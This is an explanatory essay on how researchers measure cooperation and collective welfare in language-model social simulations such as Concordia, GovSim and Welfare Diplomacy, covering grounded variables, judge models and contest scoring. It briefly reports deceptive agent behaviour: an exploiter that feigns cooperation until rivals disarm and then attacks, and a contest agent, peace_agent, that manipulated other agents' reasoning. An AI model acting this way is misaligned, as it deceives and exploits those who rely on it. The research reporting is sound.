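# Measuring cooperation and welfare in narrative simulations without formal payoffs

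## Simulations in which a language model decides what happens

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many decision-makers, called agents, act on one another and on a shared environment. Social scientists have used such models for decades, and for most of that time the agents followed short hand-written rules or chose whichever action raised a numerical score. Large language models make it possible to build agents that have a biography and a memory in plain English and act by writing a sentence about what they are trying to do. Nobody has to list the available actions beforehand, so an agent can offer a bribe, start a union or go home early.

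The environment then becomes the hard part, because ordinary simulation code can move a piece two squares to the left but cannot carry out "Alice tries to talk Bob out of fishing at night". In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) used a language model to run the environment as well. Their library, Concordia, is modeled on tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons, in which one participant tells the others what happens as a result of their characters' actions. They call the language model in that role the game master, or more plainly, the narrator.

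Researchers use these simulations to study whether agents cooperate and how well the group fares. Provisionally, cooperation means acting for mutual gain, and defection means taking a private gain at the group's expense. Collective welfare is how well the group as a whole does, under an explicit rule for combining its members' outcomes. In classical game theory, researchers can work out both cooperation and welfare from a table of payoffs. A narrated simulation has no such table unless somebody writes one, so researchers have to build the measure themselves.

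### One turn in Concordia

The experiments that Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest include a lobster fishery controlled by a local community. In an invented example, Alice, Bob and Carol share such a fishery and have agreed on a maximum number of traps.

Each agent has a long-term memory, which is a collection of sentences, and a working memory made of components. A component is a short statement about one aspect of the agent's situation, such as who Alice is, what she plans or what she has just seen. When Alice's turn comes, the program assembles these statements into a prompt and asks the language model what she does next:

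$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t))$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ stands for the states of Alice's components at step $t$, $f^a$ is the function that formats them into a prompt (in the simplest case, by joining them), and $p$ is the language model. The tilde means that the action $a_t$ is drawn at random from the texts the model might produce, so the same Alice in the same situation may act differently on a second run.

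Say the draw is "Alice sets twenty extra traps after dark". So far this is only an attempt. The narrator has a memory and components of its own, which describe the state of the world, and from these and the attempted action it produces an event statement, the sentence that records what happened as a result:

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

In this equation, $\mathbf{z}_t$ refers to the narrator's components and $f^e$ formats them. The event statement might read "Alice sets the traps, but in the dark she cuts one of Bob's lines". The simulation has no rule about cut lines. The narrator added the detail because it was a plausible continuation, and once the sentence enters the narrator's memory, it is part of the history that later events depend on.

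Some consequences need to be tracked more reliably than prose allows. A grounded variable is a quantity, such as money, votes or the remaining stock of lobsters, that the simulation records explicitly and checks for validity. In Concordia, a dedicated component stores the variable in Python, updates it after relevant events, and describes its current value to the narrator in words. If Alice tries to spend more money than she has, the narrator can tell her that the action was invalid. The experimenter chooses which variables to ground in each experiment, and everything else exists only as text. In the fishery, the grounded variables would probably include the stock and each person's money but not Bob's trust in Alice.

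After these updates the narrator sends out observations:

$$\mathbf{o}^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}))$$

The superscript $i$ marks the agent who receives the observation, $f^o$ again formats the prompt, and $\mathbf{z}_{t+1}$ is the narrator's updated picture of the world. An agent receives nothing if the narrator judges that the agent did not witness the event. This matters for studying cooperation because Bob can punish Alice for breaking the agreement only if he finds out about it, and the narrator decides whether he does.

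Vezhnevets and colleagues list four duties for the narrator:

1. It keeps the state of the world consistent and grounded.
2. It tells the agents what they can observe of that state.
3. It decides what effect their actions have on the world and on each other.
4. It resolves conflicts between actions that several agents submit.

The order of operations in the code also affects measurement. At the start of a turn, the narrator's components update and pass the agent the contents it is allowed to see. The agent then returns its attempted action. The components can respond to that attempt before the narrator writes the event statement, and they respond again afterward. A variable that the program updates at this later stage follows the narrator's account of the action. If Alice tries to steal Bob's catch and the narrator writes that she fails, Bob's holdings should not change, so a count based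 on holdings will show no theft, even though someone reading her attempted action would see one.

Some Concordia studies leave less open. The library lets an experimenter ask for a number or a choice from a list instead of free text. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), agents act by answering multiple-choice questions, and a separate component then determines whether and how the chosen action affects other agents. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) keeps the free text but divides the run into scenes, each with its own location, supporting characters and events, so that the narrator's changes to the world stay within the procedure of a laboratory experiment.

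### What a payoff table settles in advance

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent. A matrix game is little more than a table of them, and the prisoner's dilemma is the most famous example. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with its structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Each of two players either cooperates (in the story, stays silent) or defects (confesses), without knowing what the other will do. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

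| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention the payoff for mutual cooperation is the reward, R, here 3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T, here 4, and leaves the other with the sucker's payoff, S, which is 0. If both defect, each gets the punishment payoff, P, which is 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* sets out, the game follows from the ordering

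$$T > R > P > S$$

If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row either way, and the same holds for Column. So if both players follow their own interest, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea to groups of any size. He defined a social dilemma as a situation in which each individual receives a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating, whatever the others do, but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. By payoffs he meant only external consequences, such as money or security, and he distinguished them from utilities, which also include altruism, social norms and conscience. People with strong consciences may therefore cooperate even when the payoffs make the situation a dilemma.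 The distinction applies fairly directly to Concordia, where a money variable can track Alice's external gains but not whether the character in her prompt would be ashamed of them.

The payoff table labels each choice as cooperation or defection, so nobody needs to interpret what a player did. If one accepts adding up the payoffs, collective welfare is their sum: 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when one player exploits the other, and 2 for mutual defection. But in the simplest version of the game, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, payoffs show only which outcome is better and not by how much, so adding them assumes more than the dilemma itself does. If the temptation payoff rose from 4 to 100, the ordering would stay the same, but one-sided exploitation would total 100, against 6 for mutual cooperation. Leibo and colleagues exclude such cases with a further condition, 2R > T + S,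 which the numbers in the table meet.

A simulation can also have payoffs but no ready-made labels for cooperation and defection. Leibo and colleagues objected that matrix games reduce the choice to one move, whereas people in real dilemmas cooperate or defect to varying degrees over long courses of behaviour. In Gathering, one of their two video-game environments, two agents collect apples worth a reward of 1 each. They can also fire a beam, which earns nothing directly, but two hits remove the rival for a while and leave more apples for the shooter. The researchers interpreted frequent use of the beam as defection, then used the rewards to check that interpretation. They took policies that had learned little aggression as cooperators and highly aggressive ones as defectors, played them against each other, and found that the resulting rewards had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

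No such check is possible for Alice's extra traps. They are defection in Dawes's sense only if she gains from them whatever Bob and Carol do, and all three would be worse off if everybody did the same. The simulation has no rule for how the lobster stock recovers, so it can't establish either condition. The narrator may let the lobsters collapse in one run and return in the next. Vezhnevets and colleagues count it as a strength that the modeller need not specify payoffs at the outset. That is reasonable for situations that nobody understands well enough to put in a payoff table, but the modeller still needs some other basis for measuring cooperation.

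### Where a score can enter

One option is to write the score into the program before the run. The experimenter might define Alice's result as the money she holds at the end, and the group's result as the total of everyone's money plus some value for the surviving stock. The formula is public and stays the same whatever the agents write, and anyone with the log of variables can recompute the score. The score leaves out anything the experimenter did not think to count. In the fishery, that includes Bob's cut line, unless someone has made fishing gear one of the grounded variables.

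A judge model, meaning a language model that assigns scores or labels, can read what happened and score how well things turned out for each person. This number serves as the payoff would in a matrix game, and it can take account of the line, the quarrel that followed and anything else in the text. However, the rule for weighing these things is then partly inside a language model, where the experimenter cannot inspect it like a formula.

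Researchers can also score a run after it ends. In this method, called post-hoc annotation, people or a judge model label the transcript using a rubric, the written instructions on what to label and how to score it. The labels usually describe conduct, such as whether Alice broke an agreement, and not how good the result was for her. A researcher who comes to doubt the rubric can write a better one and relabel the same transcripts without rerunning the simulation.

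Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, used this last approach on a large scale. Their agents played government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three stylised systems of government. The narrator resolved the agents' actions and updated the shared state of the world, under instructions not to introduce corruption on its own. A separate judge model then examined 28,112 transcript segments. For each segment, it recorded whether it detected corruption, how severe the corruption was, how confident it was in the finding, and a weighted score. If even one segment passed the thresholds on all of these measures, the whole run was marked as a governance failure. The researchers compared the judge with human labels on 200 segments and found substantial agreement, with the judge somewhat cautious.

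They acknowledge that the one-segment rule gives longer transcripts more chances to fail. They also could not rule out that how the narrator routed interactions and settled contested actions contributed to the differences they found between systems of government. The narrator can still affect scores given at the end, because the judge reads a history that the narrator helped to write.

Most studies mix these approaches. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that combined scores for each scenario with a language model's later ratings of the logs. Even a study that relies wholly on annotation may keep part of its world in code, which limits what annotators can find in the transcript.

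Concordia's current design leaves the experimenter almost entirely free to choose how much of the world to keep in code. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the library in which the narrator, like the agents, is built from interchangeable components, each of which can combine Python with calls to a language model. A designer can hard-code any feature of the world, leave it to the narrator, or combine the two. For example, the lobster stock could follow an equation from fisheries biology while the narrator generates the weather and the gossip. If the narrator also generates the stock, a change in the catch may reflect what makes a plausible story as much as anything the fishers did.

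Vezhnevets and colleagues expect people to make this choice differently depending on their aims. Someone comparing AI systems needs standard scenarios and clear metrics, someone modelling a real society needs causes to work as they do outside the simulation, and someone generating fiction needs a good plot. They warn that one scenario cannot serve all these aims equally well, and give the example of a narrator that resolves events to make a satisfying story even when this makes them less physically consistent. In the fishery, a narrator configured for drama could raise the count of defections without any change in the agents, because a betrayal followed by a reconciliation makes a better story than three people quietly keeping to their trap limits.

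## Counting resources in program code

The basic reason to use grounded variables as measures is that a program computes them, so the narrator cannot alter them. A narrator that favours drama may add betrayals to the story, but this does not let it increase the lobster stock. If the log shows that Alice landed 40 lobsters, that is her result whether the narrator describes the haul as a triumph or a disgrace.

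A score based on counting resources is easy to audit from the log, and it has units. Ten lobsters is the same quantity in every run, whereas the difference between a 6 and a 7 on a rating scale is hard to define. Both advantages depend on the step that converts an agent's text into a value in the program.

### Turning text into a variable

The safest method is to restrict what the agent can write when the program records its choice. Vezhnevets and colleagues give the example of asking whether Alice would eat steak for dinner and allowing only yes or no. The program can store that answer without interpreting it. But if Alice would eat the steak only if Bob paid for it, she still has to pick one, and a yes in the log would leave out her condition. The experimenter gets a clean variable but has to decide in advance what Alice can do, which free text was supposed to avoid.

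Researchers can also let the agent reason freely and ask for a figure at the end. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, did this in a simulated fishery called GovSim. They ask the agent how many tons of fish it would catch, invite it to think step by step, and tell it to put the final answer after "Answer:". A program that reads such replies can fail if the agent leaves out that word, gives a range, or answers for the whole group instead of for itself. In the last case, the program receives a valid number that is several times too large.

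A function call can handle more complicated actions. A function is a named operation in the program, such as adding a meeting to a calendar, that needs certain details, called arguments, to run. In Concordia's simulated phones, a component checks each event for signs that somebody used a phone. If so, the language model chooses an app and a function and supplies the arguments, and the program runs the function. Each step can introduce an error. If the component misses the phone use, a meeting arranged in the story won't be added to the calendar. A sale function for the lobster fishery, with a buyer, a quantity and a price as arguments, would have the same weakness, because everyone in the story might remember a sale that the program never recorded in the accounts.

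The loosest arrangement leaves both the agent's text and the narrator's event statement free-form, and a component works out afterward what changed. If the event statement is "Alice sells Bob most of her catch", the component has to decide how many lobsters "most" is. If a language model makes that decision, the narrator's wording affects the score again. The score is therefore fully protected from the narrator only where the code uses the agent's own answer directly.

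Validity checks help, but they catch only impossible values. If Alice has $40 and agrees to pay Bob $10, but the program wrongly extracts $30, the payment will pass the check because she has enough money. Timing can also cause errors. Concordia can process several agents' turns at once to save time, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this often leads to inconsistencies. For example, two buyers might each get the last trap.

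### Changing a game so that welfare can be counted

Some researchers avoided most of these problems by starting from a game that already had strict rules. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power of the early twentieth century, negotiate in private and fight over territories called supply centres. The first to hold 18 centres wins. One player's gain is always another's loss, so a measure of collective welfare would give the same total however the players behaved.

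Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, therefore made three changes to the rules:

1. After each winter, a player receives welfare points equal to the number of supply centres it controls minus the number of its military units.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years, not when somebody reaches 18 centres.
3. Each player tries to collect as many welfare points as possible, and there is no winner.

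A country with six centres and two units earns 4 points that year, and with six units it earns none. Disarming therefore earns points, but it also tempts the neighbours to invade. For a simplified board with at least six players, the researchers proved that everyone can claim a centre, disarm and have no reason to deviate, provided the others would punish anyone who rearmed. They also proved that disarming earlier gives a better outcome.

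They then had language models play ten-year games against copies of themselves, five games for each condition, and combined the seven players' points into a single welfare score. GPT-4 scored highest and Claude 2.0 also did better than players who moved at random, but many of the other models did not. They next added an exploiter, which behaved like the GPT-4 agents until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed, then switched to a strategy trained for conquest, and disarmed again near the end to collect points. A single exploiter profited at the others' expense, so high welfare among copies of the same model did not mean that the agents could defend their cooperation against a player who broke it.

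The researchers could tell from the points that the agents were easy to exploit, but they had to read the games to find out why. They describe credulous agents that still attributed peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it began attacking.

Conversion also mattered here because the models had to return their orders in a fixed data format. Mukobi and colleagues reported how often the program could read the output and how often the orders were legal. A model that cannot write a legal order may earn few points without being uncooperative. The researchers did not test whether cooperative ability improves with model size, partly because the weaker models were not proficient enough at the game.

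### A fishery with a known growth rule

GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, came a year later and put a shared resource at the centre. It has three scenarios with the same arithmetic: fish in a lake, grass on a common pasture, and clean water in a river beside factories. In the fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately state how much they want to catch, the program carries out all the catches at once, and a mayor announces who took what. Then the agents talk, and may negotiate limits or complain about one another. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity:

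$$h(t+1) = \min\Big(100,\; 2\big[h(t) - \textstyle\sum_i r_i(t)\big]\Big)$$

Here $h(t)$ is the stock at the start of month $t$ and $r_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s catch that month. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. The program keeps track of the fish and the language models only play the fishers, so no narrator is involved.

If all five catch 10 tons each, 50 tons remain and double to 100, and they can repeat this every month. If they try to catch 12 tons each, the stock falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake. Over a year, each of them gets 120 tons under the first plan and 32 under the second.

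A known growth rule also lets us calculate how a single act changes each agent's total catch, which nobody could do for Alice's extra traps. Suppose one agent takes 15 tons in the first month while the others take 10. The lake recovers only to 90 tons. If everyone then keeps to the new sustainable catch of 9 tons, the greedy agent ends the year with 114 tons instead of 120, and the others end with 109. If it takes the extra 5 tons in the last month instead, it keeps the full gain. Dawes's definition of defection requires a private gain, so the early grab looks more like a miscalculation than a defection, at least if the others respond in this way.

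Piatti and colleagues used several measures because they thought no single number could describe the whole outcome. Survival time is the number of months before collapse, and survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. Gain is an agent's total catch. Efficiency is the group's catch as a share of what it could have taken sustainably, which is 50 tons a month or 600 in all. Equality is 100 when everyone catches the same amount, and over-usage is the percentage of actions that exceed the sustainable level. They tested fifteen models, with five runs in each scenario. The averages for four of them were:

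| Model | Survival rate (%) | Months survived | Gain per agent | Efficiency (%) | Equality | Over-usage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 9.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 94.4 | 10.8 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7 | 6.9 | 58.5 | 48.8 | 91.4 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0 | 6.6 | 62.4 | 52.0 | 93.6 | 15.7 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 91.0 | 35.7 |

These models date from early 2024 or before, so the figures don't show how current systems behave. Because the scoring rules are published, a reader can still check both the results and the rules. Five agents with a gain of 66 units each make 330, which is 55% of 600 and matches the efficiency in the table. The formula for over-usage, however, compares one agent's catch with a threshold that the paper defines for the whole group. For a full lake, that threshold is 50 tons, while each fisher's share would be 10. The researchers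 presumably meant the share.

A single column can be misleading, as Claude-3 Haiku's row shows. Its agents exhausted the resource in the first month, yet their equality score is almost the same as that of Claude-3 Opus. Some of that equality may come from how GovSim allocates fish. When the agents ask for more than the lake contains, the program hands out the fish at random, one unit at a time, which tends to even out the shares of agents who all asked for a great deal. The log of their catches then doesn't show how much each of them wanted.

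The choice of variable also affects what the experiment seems to show about communication. Piatti and colleagues found that over-usage rose by 22% when they stopped the agents from talking, and concluded that communication is critical for cooperation. They report in their appendix that equality fell too, but the changes in survival time, gain and efficiency were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's fishers kept the fish stock from collapsing for all 12 months with or without conversation, but their over-usage was 0.35% with it and 31.67% without. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which examines the same simulation, counts a run as cooperative if the agents use the resource sustainably without depleting it. If survival is the test, GPT-4o's fishers did as well without conversation as with it.

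### The same economy with and without a narrator

Unlike these two simulations, the one in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) has a narrator as well as counters. For comparison, Dizaji also built a similar economy without language models. Its agents learned by trial and error which actions earned them reward (reinforcement learning). Both versions had six agents who used wood, stone and iron to build three types of house. Three were skilled builders, and the other three were novices who could buy houses or building skill from them.

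Dizaji asked which system of government would encourage agents to build houses rather than only trade in houses or skill. The systems differed in who decided how to invest tax revenue in the three materials. Under the first, each agent decided for itself. Under the second, a central planner followed the agents' votes, and under the third, the planner decided alone. The planner also set the taxes. In the Concordia version, the narrator took that role.

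Dizaji measured the learning agents' ratios of houses built to houses traded and of houses built to sales of skill. Both were highest when the planner followed the votes. In the Concordia version, a component tracked each agent's materials, houses, trades, votes and taxes. When the narrator was instructed to pursue equality, the agents seemed to build the most houses and trade the most skill under the planner that decided alone. When it was instructed to pursue productivity, they seemed to build and trade the most when each agent decided for itself.

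This is weak evidence about governments, because Dizaji ran only one simulation for each combination of settings. It is also hard to tell whether the two versions disagree, because one set of results consists of ratios and the other of counts, and only the learning agents maximise a reward. Houses mean the same thing in both versions, though, and without some such common variable the two could not be compared. Dizaji also found a hallucination in one of the written summaries of the Concordia runs, even though a component was tracking the quantities.

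### Acts that have no variable

In one of the example prompts that Piatti and colleagues print, a fisher called John reminds himself to think before the next meeting about how much each of them could contribute to a collective fund. Jack has proposed the fund for conserving the lake and dealing with unforeseen circumstances. Fishers can change GovSim's variables only by catching fish, so John cannot pay into the fund. The measures therefore miss what looks like the beginning of an institution, unless John's willingness to pay changes his catch.

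The lobster fishery has the same problem. If Carol gives up a day's fishing to mend the line that Alice cut, her catch falls and the log doesn't show that she helped anyone, so a measure based on income would make her look unlucky or lazy instead of generous. If Bob threatens to sink Alice's boat unless she removes her extra traps, and she gives in, the stock recovers just as it would after a friendly agreement, which makes an intimidated group look cooperative. More runs will not average out these errors. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that their measures depend only on the players' points, and say that future research should find a way to tell cooperation from collusion.

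Someone who prefers variables can argue that acts that matter usually affect the resource sooner or later. An experimenter can also estimate the effect of something the code doesn't track by removing it, as Piatti and colleagues did with conversation. This reasoning works well for judging whether the lake survives, but less well for judging whether the agents cooperate, because switching off all conversation removes threats as well as promises.

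Omitting the same acts for every model keeps a ranking fair only if the models use those acts to the same extent. A model that helps mostly by mending lines would rank below one that helps by catching less, even if both helped the group equally.

The most constructive reply is to let the agents create rules that the program can carry out. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended the GovSim fishery in this way. After each harvest, the agents talk and may propose a law written as a short Python program. A law can change catch limits, penalties, the agents' savings, a common treasury, or who belongs to the group. The simulation first runs the proposal on a copy of the world and returns an invalid law to its author for up to two repairs. One check is that a law may move money but not create any. If a majority approves the law, the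 program applies it in every later round. Jack's fund could exist here as a treasury with compulsory contributions.

Each agent in this version needs seven units of fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings do not cover them. On Rehm's main measure, a run is a success if it lasts all 12 rounds and no agent drops out through poverty. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models. In a plentiful fishery, the success rate was 52.5% without laws and 75.0% with them. The difference has a p-value of .035, or .211 after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons, so it is suggestive at best. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, laws barely raised the success rate, from 0% to 2.5%.

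Two further changes each raised that last figure to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. One let the models reason at length before deciding, and the other started the group with 100 units in the treasury. With extra reasoning, all eleven successful groups had reduced their membership, whereas with the treasury, ten of the eleven kept all five members and shared out the money. Both outcomes count as successes under Rehm's measure because it separates deliberate removal from poverty.

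Rehm could see the difference because membership was one of the variables. The design therefore answers part of the objection, since the agents can invent rules that the researcher didn't anticipate. But they can build those rules only from quantities the researcher defined, so no law could require Alice to apologise to Bob, or credit Carol for her day's work on his line.

### Counters that the agents can see

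A variable that agents can see may change how they behave. GovSim's instructions give each fisher the lake's capacity, the fish's reproduction rate, and the price of $1,000 per ton. If a model was trained on the literature about shared resources, its training data probably includes this problem, and it may reproduce an answer from there. Vezhnevets and colleagues raise the same concern about the prisoner's dilemma, which many papers in language models' training data discuss.

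In one GovSim experiment, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' memories stating the most each could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and gain rose by 29 units. This does not prove that the agents recognised a familiar game, because the sentence also spared them a calculation that many of the models did badly. But the four-month increase is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and Claude-3 Opus in the main results, so the choice of what to display can matter more than the choice of model.

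Rehm found an even larger effect in votes on expelling a member. Before each vote, the simulation shows the agents a preview of the law's effects. In a controlled replay of one such vote, 8% of the ballots approved the law when the preview named someone who would have to leave at once. When the removal would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no effects, 55% approved it. The two laws also differed in timing, so the preview may not explain the whole gap. But giving the voters the full source code did not close the gap, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.

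Hiding the counters is the obvious remedy, though it changes the situation under study. A component in Concordia can show each agent only its own part of a variable, and GovSim can switch off the mayor's monthly report. But fishers who do not know how much the others caught will find it hard to hold anyone to a limit.

Defenders can also point out that people in real fisheries weigh their catch and count their money, so an agent that sees these figures is in a realistic position. That seems right for fish and dollars, but it would not be right for Bob's trust in Alice. People in a real fishing village never see trust as a number, and if the program stored it as one and showed it to Alice, she might start working to raise it.

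## Letting a language model judge the outcomes

A judge model could give Carol credit for mending Bob's line even though no variable records it. The experimenter gives the judge the event statements and a description of what each fisher wants, and asks how well things turned out for each of them:

$$r_i \sim J(\cdot \mid e_{1:T},\, g_i)$$

Here $e_{1:T}$ stands for the event statements from a run of $T$ steps, $g_i$ for the goals of agent $i$, and $J$ for the judge model. Like the actions and events, the score $r_i$ is sampled, so the judge may score the same transcript differently a second time.

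A language model judge suits narrated simulations because free text keeps producing outcomes the experimenter did not foresee. Alice might buy Bob's boat and hire him to run it, or the three fishers might open a shop together. The judge can assign a value to such events the first time they happen, so the experimenter doesn't have to add variables or run the simulation again.

A judge can also take context into account. If Alice gives Bob ten lobsters, the log records the same transfer whether she is repaying a debt, helping him through a bad week or bribing him to keep quiet about her traps. The transcript often makes the reason clear. The same result can be worth more to one person than to another, and a judge given their goals can allow for this.

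*Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game built around such differences. A central program tells three language-model agents how much to contribute to a public good. Each agent has a hidden persona, one of four types that draw on a classification from experimental economics, and its payoff is a satisfaction score. The researchers had the language model rate outcomes in advance under each persona's prompt, then used the same table of scores for every method they compared.

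Fixing the scores in advance removes the randomness of fresh judgements, and anyone can inspect the table. But this works only because the game has a limited number of outcomes, so it loses the judge's main advantage. Shi and colleagues also have a version that replaces the model's ratings with a formula, so one can check whether a finding depends on the judge.

### Individual returns as a sign of cooperation

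The main example of scoring cooperation in narrated simulations is the Concordia Contest, which ran in late 2024 as part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its design follows a 2023 contest that did not use language models. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes that earlier contest, in which trained agents moved around simple video-game worlds and collected rewards from the game engine. The paper defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to pursue one's own goals while raising social welfare, across many environments and partners.

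They did not rank entries by welfare, however. Suppose a scenario has $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal agents, meaning the agents under test, and $R_i$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect. The two quantities that matter are then

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{focal}} R_i \qquad\qquad w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

The contest ranked entries by $\bar R$, the focal agents' average return, while social welfare was $w$, the total for everybody.

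A focal agent's score can rise while the group's welfare falls. Suppose one focal agent joins four background agents supplied by the experimenter. If all five cooperate, each gets 6, for a total of 30. If the focal agent exploits the others, it gets 10 and they get 2 each, for a total of 18, so welfare falls by 40%. A contest that ranks entries by their own returns therefore needs scenarios in which exploiting others doesn't increase an entry's return.

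Trivedi and colleagues restricted the contest to scenarios in which agents can reach their goals while promoting welfare. They also tested every entry in two modes. In visitor mode, the focal agents are a minority among background agents. In resident mode, they are the majority, so an exploitative agent mostly meets copies of itself. If four such copies reduce one another's scores to 2 each, the entry's losses in resident mode cancel its gains in visitor mode.

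The Concordia Contest kept both modes. Smith and colleagues call a scenario cooperation-eliciting when the focal agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. Because of the "only if", they can read a high individual score as evidence of cooperation. Much of the measurement therefore happens before anybody runs an agent, when the designers decide what the scenario will reward.

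Bargaining shows how hard it is to meet this condition exactly. If a merchant paid 2 coins for a basket of fruit and a buyer can resell it for 5, any price in between gives them a joint gain of 3 coins. At a price of 3.50 each gains 1.50, while at 4.50 the seller gains 2.50 and the buyer 0.50. The seller gains nothing without a deal, so a positive score requires mutual gain, but the size of the score also depends on how hard the seller bargained. Sellers who bargain harder lose more deals, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

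### Five settings and one small model

The contest had five families of scenarios, which Smith and colleagues call substrates:

| Family | What happens | Where the mutual gain lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then choose moves in small games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Keeping to cooperative moves over a series of games |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs decide where to go, and a pub may close unexpectedly | Ending up in the same place |
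| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds | Making deals that benefit both sides |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers facing wage cuts decide each day whether to strike | Enough workers striking to raise everyone's wages |
| State Formation | Two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance | A joint defence that both villages support and contribute to |

Contestants first tested their agents on public scenarios during a development phase. The organisers then scored the final entries on 14 scenarios that the contestants had not seen, with changes to the time, place, number of players and background agents. Some background agents were naive altruists, some stubbornly stuck to one course of action, and some cooperated only under certain conditions. Contestants also did not know which character their agent would play, or that character's life history. Several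 reported much higher scores in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues take this as a possible sign that contestants had tuned their agents to the public scenarios, a problem that held-out scenarios are meant to expose.

Contestants wrote only the program around the language model, such as its memory, prompts and any calculations. Every entry ran on the same model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, so that a team with more money couldn't win by using a better one. This makes comparisons between entries fairer but limits what we can infer from the scores about language models in general. The model was small for the job even in 2024. Google DeepMind's *A library for generative social simulation*, the installation guide for Concordia, mentions tests with a 340-billion-parameter model. Smith and colleagues name no other model for running the scenarios,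 so the narrator and any judge presumably used Gemma 2 as well.

The designers put uncooperative background agents in some held-out scenarios to see whether entries could protect themselves, and they acknowledge that the test scenarios gave agents many chances to exploit irrational behaviour. At least one team designed its agent to use these chances. The agent, peace_agent, repeated other agents' stated actions in altered form to manipulate their reasoning, and the team described the environment as zero-sum. In scenarios that reward such tactics, a high return is evidence of strategic skill but not necessarily of cooperation.

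### How the contest scored an outcome

Smith and colleagues describe the score in three ways in the contest report. In the general protocol, they base it on the proportion of agents in the scenario who play jointly cooperative strategies, which avoids comparing one agent's welfare with another's. In the details of the contest, they say that agents received cooperation scores based on their individual returns. They add that every environment had a reward model, a language model that assigned numbers to agents according to the outcomes the narrator had generated. In the original call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation had promised a ranking by average returns.

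The choice of measure matters when, for example, four of five workers strike and win a raise for everyone while the focal agent keeps working. The proportion of cooperators is 80%, all of them background agents. The focal agent has the highest return of the five because it gets paid during the strike and shares in the raise afterwards. A reward model might score the focal agent's outcome high for the money, or low because its colleagues no longer speak to it. The three measures agree only if the scenario makes strike-breaking a losing choice.

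The published results look more like the output of a formula with a known range than simple proportions. The researchers rescaled the raw scores using a theoretical minimum and maximum for each scenario, which would be unnecessary for a number that already runs from 0 to 1. Some raw scores were also minus infinity, which is impossible for a proportion and odd for a rating, although a program might record minus infinity when a judge fails to return a number.

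The settings differ in how much judging they need. The small games in Reality Show have payoff tables, so a program can look up the result once it has each player's move. For Haggling, it needs the agreed price and what the fruit is worth to each side. For Labor Collective Action, it needs the number of strikers and the wages. For Pub Coordination, it needs a record of who went where, who likes which pub, and which pubs were open. State Formation is the hardest to reduce to a formula. A program could count contributions to the common defence, but an elder also has to satisfy villagers with various demands, and deciding whether they are satisfied largely requires interpreting what happened.

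Most of what Smith and colleagues say would be consistent if a language model read the event statements to determine what each agent did, such as whether it joined the strike, and a program then looked up the payoff. The descriptions make this plausible for four of the five families but don't establish it. Anyone who reuses the contest should check the scoring code, which is public in version 1.8.9 of Concordia. The current library is unsuitable for this check because version 2.0 reorganised it, as Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0* explains.

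Later work by Shi and colleagues does not settle the question either. They used Concordia as one of three test environments and say they did not design its payoffs. Their general method treats each agent's reward as a known function of the situation and everyone's actions, but that function need not be a formula. In their public-goods game, it can be a table of scores that a language model produced in advance.

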